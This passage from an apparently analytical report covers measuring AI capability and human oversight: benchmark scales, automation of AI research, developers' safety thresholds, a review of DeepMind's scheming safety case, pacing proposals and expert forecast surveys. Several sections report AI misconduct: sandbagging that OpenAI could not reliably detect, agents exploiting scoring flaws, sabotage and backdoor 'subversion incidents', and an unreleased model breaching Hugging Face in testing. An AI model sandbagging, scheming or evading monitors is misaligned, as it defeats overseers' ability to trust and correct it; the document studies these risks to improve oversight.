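The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger than this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam puts the horizon on real internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours.

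Naam is right that these numbers should not be used interchangeably, but the ratio probably overstates how wrong METR's are. Naam infers the longer figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from direct measurements. If the companies' staff also judged task length by how long the tasks would take them, the difference between insiders and contractors could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a manager who wants to know what an agent can do unsupervised should put more weight on the companies' figures, because they come from the kind of work the manager would hand over.

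### One scale for models and benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few months or years. At first every model scores close to zero, and eventually every model scores close to the maximum, so no single benchmark can compare an old model with a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking many benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

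Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b is large if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard and small if they vary widely in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2 and the model's capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, the model scores σ(1), or about 73%.

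Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

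To make these numbers easier to interpret, they related them to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The formula gives a time horizon of 108 minutes for o3, close to METR's 110. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. The capability score, C, explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because the formula is exponential, small errors in C produce large errors in the horizon. An error of 0.2, about the spread among the ten best models at the time, roughly doubles or halves the estimate.

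The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same method in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which it updates continuously and rescales to make the numbers easier to read. The index works well for ranking models that were tested on different benchmarks. It works less well for the most capable models, because few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

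A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An overseer choosing a monitor for a coding agent would therefore want the programming result rather than the overall score.

The equation doesn't require the test-taker to be an AI system, so human experts could have a capability score too, but it is hard to decide who the expert would be. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and hardly any human would have enough scores to be included. Published human scores usually come from a different group for each test, such as doctors for a medical exam and chemists for chemistry questions. Combining them would produce a score for a group of specialists,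 not for any one person. An AI system could rank below that group and still beat any individual across the full range of tests. Even a system that ranks above the group could be worse than the specialist who supervises it.

### Profiles instead of a single score

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which measures different abilities separately. It rates how much each test question demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. A model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile can help predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

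The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 for policymakers, have five levels in each of nine areas, including language, social interaction, creativity and handling objects. Experts assign the levels by judging the available evidence. They placed the technology of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area, but those ratings are now well out of date.

ADeLe is more useful than the OECD's indicators for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task, because it works question by question and the indicators are too coarse. However, the indicators include social and physical abilities that written tests mostly don't measure. Social ability matters for the "strategically superhuman" agents described earlier, which would rely on persuasion and coalition-building. But the OECD's top level is human equivalence, so a system that far exceeded people at persuasion would get the same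 rating as one that matched them.

### Tests scored against people

The *Remote Labor Index* gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

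That is very fast progress in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects. A success means only that its work was at least as good as the professional's. A client would also have to work out which results are among the 41.3% that succeed.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. This is compatible with the freelance results, because a freelancer delivers a finished product from a brief, while an employee is also supposed to know what the organisation needs.

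METR found something similar when it asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few tasks of this kind, so they are a poor basis for estimating how fast judgement is improving.

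ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Fable 5.2 79% on the standard setup, according to two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%.

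The difference of almost 30 points between Astra's two results comes from the software around the model. A developer who tested only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do for a user with better tools. Because Astra scored 100%, the test can't measure any further improvement. A perfect score also isn't evidence of superhuman ability, since ordinary people can solve the games.

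### Why "twice as capable" may mean nothing

Saying how many times more capable one model is than another is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, as length does and temperature in Celsius does not. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires only equal intervals, meaning that a one-unit step is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. No scale of general AI capability has been proved to have either property.

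Ho and colleagues' equation predicts exactly the same scores if every capability C is replaced by e^C and every difficulty D by e^D, with the curve rewritten to match. Their formula for time horizons provides a third scale for capability.

| Scale | GPT-4 | o1-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, C | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 1.7 |
| e^C | 4.95 | 8.67 | 14.2 | 2.9 |
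| Estimated time horizon (minutes) | 3.8 | 30 | 181 | 48 |

GPT-5 is 1.7, 2.9 or 48 times as capable as GPT-4, depending on the scale. On the same scales, o1-mini is 53%, 40% or 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Only the order of the three models is the same on every scale.

The same problem affects the question of whether AI progress is accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time. On the time-horizon scale, the same progress is exponential. Neither description is more correct unless there is an independent reason to prefer one of the scales.

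The time horizon has an advantage here because minutes have a true zero. A model with twice the horizon can complete tasks that take people twice as long, at the same success rate. But this does not make it twice as capable, and equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

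Elo ratings avoid some of these difficulties because a difference in rating corresponds to a chance of winning. But they require head-to-head results, and most work isn't a contest. For decisions about oversight, it is usually enough to check whether the system meets a required success rate on a specific task, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

### Who can mark superhuman work?

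Every score depends on who or what decides which answers are right. Suppose experts write the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions and get 80% of them right. A system that is always right will score only 80%, because it loses a mark wherever the experts were wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the experts', will agree with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions. A system that copies the experts' answers, mistakes included, will score 100%. Once some systems are more accurate than the people who wrote the key, the scores can rank them below less accurate systems.

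The problem does not arise when something other than expert opinion decides the result. The rules of chess determine who won, a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, and later events show whether a forecast was right. Some engineering tasks also avoid the problem, because a computer can time a program however strange its code looks. METR's method loses part of this advantage because it counts a run as a success if it reaches a level set by human performance. A program that barely matches the human one therefore gets the same score as one that is ten times faster.

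These exceptions are not a representative sample of work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capabilities and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically, so they can reward correct ones during training. AI capabilities may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to verify. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, calls tasks that depend on judgement "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

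The clearest evidence of superhuman ability will tend to come from fields where an overseer can use the same mechanical check that researchers used to measure it. A superhuman theorem prover, for example, is relatively easy to supervise because an overseer can check its proofs mechanically. Where no such check exists, overseers are in more danger and less likely to get any warning from measurements.

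Scoring also requires oversight of the models being tested. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to look for runs in which an agent exploited a scoring flaw, and several people then review the suspicious ones. Any cheating they miss will inflate the time horizon, while a model that deliberately did badly, known as sandbagging, would lower it. OpenAI found that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, which is a reason to treat capability scores with more caution as models get harder to monitor.

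### What capability scores leave out about oversight

Each of these measures tests what a system can do without involving an overseer, and is at most indirectly relevant to one or two of the ways oversight can fail.

| Measure | Failure of oversight it bears on most | What it would need to include |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Too much work, or work that comes too fast | The time it takes to check the work |
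| Epoch Capabilities Index | The overseer cannot understand the work | The ability of the particular overseer |
| ADeLe and the OECD indicators | The overseer cannot understand the work in a given field | Whether people can check answers they could not produce |
| Remote Labor Index | People lose the skill or authority to intervene | Whether clients stop employing people who could judge the result |
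| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions or reasoning stay hidden | Whether a monitor would notice what the system had learned |

The last inference is the weakest. A system that can quickly work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might also work out what a monitoring system is designed to detect, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test that.

The time horizon has the most practical connection to human oversight, but agents with the same horizon can require different numbers of reviewers, depending on how long their work takes to check. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 3 hours that would take a person 12. If a person needs 3 hours to check the work properly, one reviewer can just keep up with one agent. If checking takes 6 hours, the company needs two reviewers for every agent, and if a test suite cuts it to 20 minutes, one reviewer can handle nine agents.

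A general score such as the ECI cannot fill this gap. In the games between Guards and Houdinis, success rates for the same difference in general ability varied greatly with the kind of oversight.

Researchers could adapt METR's method to measure human reviewers. They would plant serious errors in AI work on tasks of different lengths, ask people to review it, and fit the same kind of curve to the share of errors caught. The curve would show the task length at which a reviewer misses half of the serious errors, and researchers could track this alongside the models' own horizons. The test would cover only errors that somebody knew how to plant, so for superhuman work it would again depend on finding someone who could mark the answers.

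## Automation of AI research and the thresholds developers set

Reviewers matter most when they review AI research, because that research produces the next system people will have to oversee. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI to do this research and engineering: choosing ideas, writing and running experiments, and analysing the results. It ranges from chatbots that suggest hypotheses to teams of AI agents that do the whole job. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet that AI generates half of Google's new code.

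### Why automation is an early warning

Automation can widen the oversight gap (the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved) before a stronger model exists. Many copies of an automated researcher could work around the clock, which would speed up capability research and multiply the experiments, code and decisions that need review. The company might then employ fewer researchers. Those who remained would do less of the work themselves and could lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. If only a handful remained, they could decide whether to develop a dangerous capability with few checks on their decision.

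Automation would speed up safety research too, but perhaps by less. Chan and colleagues note that progress in safety is harder to measure, since a system that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. A smaller speed-up would fit the evidence that AI has improved fastest in fields where a machine can check the answers.

Automation could also improve oversight by giving researchers more time for review and producing better monitoring tools. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software that still does roughly what they intended. The comparison is limited because AI systems make mistakes more often than compilers do and might hide them. Companies may also use the time they save to make models more capable. A figure for how much research AI does is therefore a reason to examine oversight more closely,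 but it doesn't show whether oversight is getting better or worse.

### Fourteen things to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Many of them bear on more than one question, so the grouping below is approximate.

| Question | Metric | What a company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a paper |
| Extent of automation | Comparison with people | Results for people, AI, and both together on the same tasks |
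| Extent of automation | Use of computing power | The share that goes to each research activity |
| Extent of automation | Capital share | Computing costs as a share of all AI research spending |
| Extent of automation | Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval |
| Pace of progress | Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed for a fixed score |
| Pace of progress | Staff surveys | How much time AI saves, by task and team |
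| Pace of progress | Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Oversight | Red-teaming | The share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch |
| Oversight | Misalignment tests | How models deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests |
| Oversight | High-stakes decisions | The part AI plays in major research decisions |
| Oversight | Researcher time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing its work |
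| Oversight | Retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review |
| Oversight | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research |

The metric on high-stakes decisions is a survey that staff would complete when they launch a training run, divide computing power between teams or release a model. They would say whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it, if they did. A company could add the questions to its existing sign-off process. The answers would be subjective, and researchers may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. Recommendations that people adopt unchanged may also be good, so a second metric is needed to record how the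 decisions turned out. Because the answers would reveal company strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments.

Software could measure how researchers spend their time by sorting what is on their screens into categories such as writing code, prompting an AI and reviewing its output. A shift from research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent reviewing directly measure effort on oversight. However, those hours are hard to interpret without knowing how much work was reviewed. If researchers double their reviewing from four to eight hours a week while AI output grows fivefold, the review time per item falls by 60%. The software would also miss mental effort and thinking away from the screen, and staff may object to it as surveillance.

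Retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap. A company would take random samples of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and logs from training runs. For each item, it would record who reviewed it and how, whether AI helped with the review, and any defects, including how serious they were and when they were found. If defects became more common while the level of review stayed the same, the work would probably need more oversight.

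Several things can make the results misleading. Companies tend to review risky changes most thoroughly, so heavily reviewed work could contain more defects even if the review was excellent. Randomly assigning some items to extra review would give a fairer comparison. Recent work will look better than older work because its defects have had less time to surface. Chan and colleagues also note that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

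A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, planting a backdoor or manipulating an evaluation. The company would record the context, the severity and how it detected the attempt, and would judge whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Systems may evade detection, so a steady count does not necessarily mean that attempts are steady. Eight recorded incidents could mean 10 attempts with 80% detected, or 40 attempts with 20% detected. The red-teaming metric can help distinguish these cases because it gives the detection rate for attempts that the company staged, but only if real attempts are about as easy to catch as staged ones.

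### Figures that companies have published

According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI says that an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week from a layered monitoring system. A review that arrives after a session can come too late to stop a code change from being accepted.

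Coverage figures also depend on what the company counts. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The figure of 99.9% coverage of coding traffic can still be accurate, because it does not include this model. Underestimating a model's capability can therefore directly reduce oversight of it.

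Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to public descriptions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Help Net Security. They found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw that approval. They also describe a slower danger, in which agents write code and tests that later become the standard for judging new work, so an agent's blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them. The researchers could not observe daily practice, so someone inside each company may hold the missing responsibilities. They recommend publishing aggregate indicators and giving the full data to a designated auditor.

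### What triggers stronger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in a risk area, OpenAI does not deploy the model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

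GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) attributes the rating to the model's ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already decided on 7 August that Astra might meet the threshold, and had extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Acting on preliminary evidence was sensible, since a false alarm would mostly have caused delay.

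In the expanded monitoring, classifiers read the model's activations at every word or part of a word it generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default is much safer than requiring proof of misconduct first. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

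OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company also had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Even if everything went to plan, noticing a problem and deciding what to do could take up to an hour, so stopping jobs faster would hardly shorten the response.

Google DeepMind's framework sets *critical capability levels* in three areas: misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. This assumption is safe only if capability doesn't rise between tests by more than the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level. Astra jumped from about 6 to 40 minutes in the difficulty of mathematics problems solved without written reasoning,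 which suggests that a margin based on past trends can be too small.

Anthropic has added a fixed waiting period that does not depend on test results. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

| Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High capability | No deployment until risks are sufficiently low |
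| OpenAI: Critical capability | Safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI: possible breach of a critical security boundary | A pause, unless staff can rule it out within 30 minutes |
| Google DeepMind: model below an alert threshold | Nothing further until the next regular test |
| Anthropic: new model that advances the frontier | No use in capability research for 14 days |

The capability thresholds concern what a model could do. A developer could cross one while its monitors still worked well, and a model below every threshold could be very hard to monitor. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Safeguards that begin only at release therefore look increasingly inadequate.

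### A safety case under outside review

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, which argued that it was incapable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation.
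2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both are true, the conclusion follows. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the conclusion did not follow. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

The reviewers disputed the first premise with two historical cases. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made one bad change, without stealth, and the ordinary controls failed. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss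 falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a misaligned model with the same access could make such a change deliberately.

The demand for top human-level stealth also rests on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind describes its support for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. They call this "an intuitive analogy". The analogy is particularly weak for AI because copies of a model can work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and all make the same mistake at once.

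The reviewers rated the tests supporting the second premise slightly higher. They thought the tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack stealth in real use. The case also did not rule out sandbagging on those tests. OpenAI's doubts about whether it could detect sandbagging by Astra suggest that this has since become harder to rule out.

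The safety case also did not specify the conditions it covered or how long it would remain valid. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The period of validity matters because developers work to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the case.

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was exploratory research, some of the criticism is too harsh. They also praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. The objection to the human baseline matters whatever the document was for, because DeepMind uses that baseline to decide how much stealth would be dangerous.

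### Developers' own verdicts

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. Making the safety argument earlier means it can still affect training. DeepMind's example suggests that someone outside the company should also read that argument.

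In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Readers would want to know how much that rating relies on tests, because a pre-release version of the model nearly always considered whether it was being tested. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that an outside evaluator review each frontier developer's tests and risk reports and publish the findings.

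The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic has the highest overall grade and OpenAI leads on risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. These grades are useful for comparing companies, but they cannot replace a review of whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use.

### Slowing down to let oversight catch up

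If automation makes AI research move faster than people can review it, one response is to slow the research. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

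Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and broader control of the pace of progress. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei suggests the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

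Anthropic is testing the same idea with its own 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

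One clear advantage of a fixed wait is that it limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Even if automation reduced all other delays to zero, a 60-day wait would allow only six generations a year and a 90-day wait only four. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. During the wait, Anthropic could also keep using its previous model for capability research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that AI systems would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once they start improving themselves. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, compared with about 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The objection seems right about the present rule. Two weeks is also too short for a review like the one DeepMind's safety case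 received, which took about four months of one person's work. Six full-time reviewers would have needed about three weeks for a single round.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to Amodei's goal of having Anthropic lead a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices. A leading company also pushes its rivals to build more capable models. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think getting rivals to copy them is worth a faster race.

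Other critics question Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Audits and resident evaluators could burden small companies more than large ones. However, a wait for models that advance the frontier would mainly affect the leading companies, and Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm. The criticism is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic set the length of the wait, but a weak reason to reject the wait altogether.

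A fixed number of days has no connection to whether oversight has caught up. OpenAI has proposed a condition more closely tied to oversight, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit, but leaves open where the limit should be and what would count as passing the check. Perplexity is a reasonable trigger, since OpenAI found that lower perplexity goes with more reasoning that a monitor cannot read. To pass the check, a developer should have to produce more direct evidence, such as the share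 of staged sabotage that its monitors catch.

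## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

How quickly developers need such checks depends partly on when much stronger AI arrives. The oldest way to estimate that is to ask people who work on AI. Surveys have produced dates from 2030 to 2164 for very similar events, and much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded and who was asked. On questions about AI's abilities that have since been resolved, most forecasters underestimated progress.

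### From individual answers to a single date

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Half of the respondents got *fixed-years* questions, such as how likely AI is to be able to do something within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got *fixed-probabilities* questions, which asked how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

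Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points to get a probability for every year. They then average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The averaging method can matter a great deal. Suppose Ana thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 10 years, and Ben thinks it has a 50% chance of happening within 100. If both use the simplest gamma curve, the chance that the event has happened after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10) for Ana and 1 − 2^(−t/100) for Ben.

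| Way of combining the two answers | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Average of the two dates | 55 |
| Geometric mean of the two dates | 32 |
| Average of the two curves | 26 |

After 26 years, Ana's probability is 83.5% and Ben's is 16.5%, which average 50%. If Ben had said 1,000 years instead of 100, the average of the dates would rise to 505 years, but the average of the curves would reach 50% after 49 years. Averaging curves therefore keeps a few very late answers from dominating the result, but it gives confident early answers a lot of influence.

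Many surveys report the median respondent's date, but this works less well when some people answer "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) left such answers out of the medians in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey from 2012–13. Few respondents answered "never" when asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, but 28 of the 170 did when asked about a 90% chance. If those 28 answers had counted as later than any year, the median would have been the year by which 60% of the remaining answers fell, not 50%. The published median of 2075 for a 90% chance is therefore too early as a summary of everyone's views.

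### Surveys up to 2023

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of the 123 respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were much more optimistic, though they were asked about a less demanding event. The next large surveys were the 2016 round of the AI Impacts series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019).

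| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2018 | Attendees of three conferences | AI can automate 90% of current human tasks | 2043 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 |

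Beating people at every task is much harder than matching a typical person in most professions, so the later date in 2016 doesn't show that experts had lost confidence. The samples also differed. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65% of attendees at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but only 10% of members of a Greek AI association. The median date was 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for a group of highly cited researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise found earlier dates among attendees of a conference on human-level AI.

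A 15% response rate makes this kind of bias possible. Grace and colleagues checked for it and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of the answers came from people who hadn't given the question much thought.

### How wording moves the date

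In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked other respondents when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than for all *tasks*. Both questions concern feasibility, so slow adoption or laws that protect jobs can't explain the gap. The two answers seem inconsistent, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too.

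Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents also had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem further away.

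Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the estimated date by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both forms, so a different mix would have produced a different year.

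These effects make it unwise to treat 2047 as what AI researchers believe. The shift towards earlier dates across surveys that used the same questions is much better supported than the dates themselves. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks moved by only one year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier.

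### Panels and platforms since 2025

Newer projects survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. It includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public.

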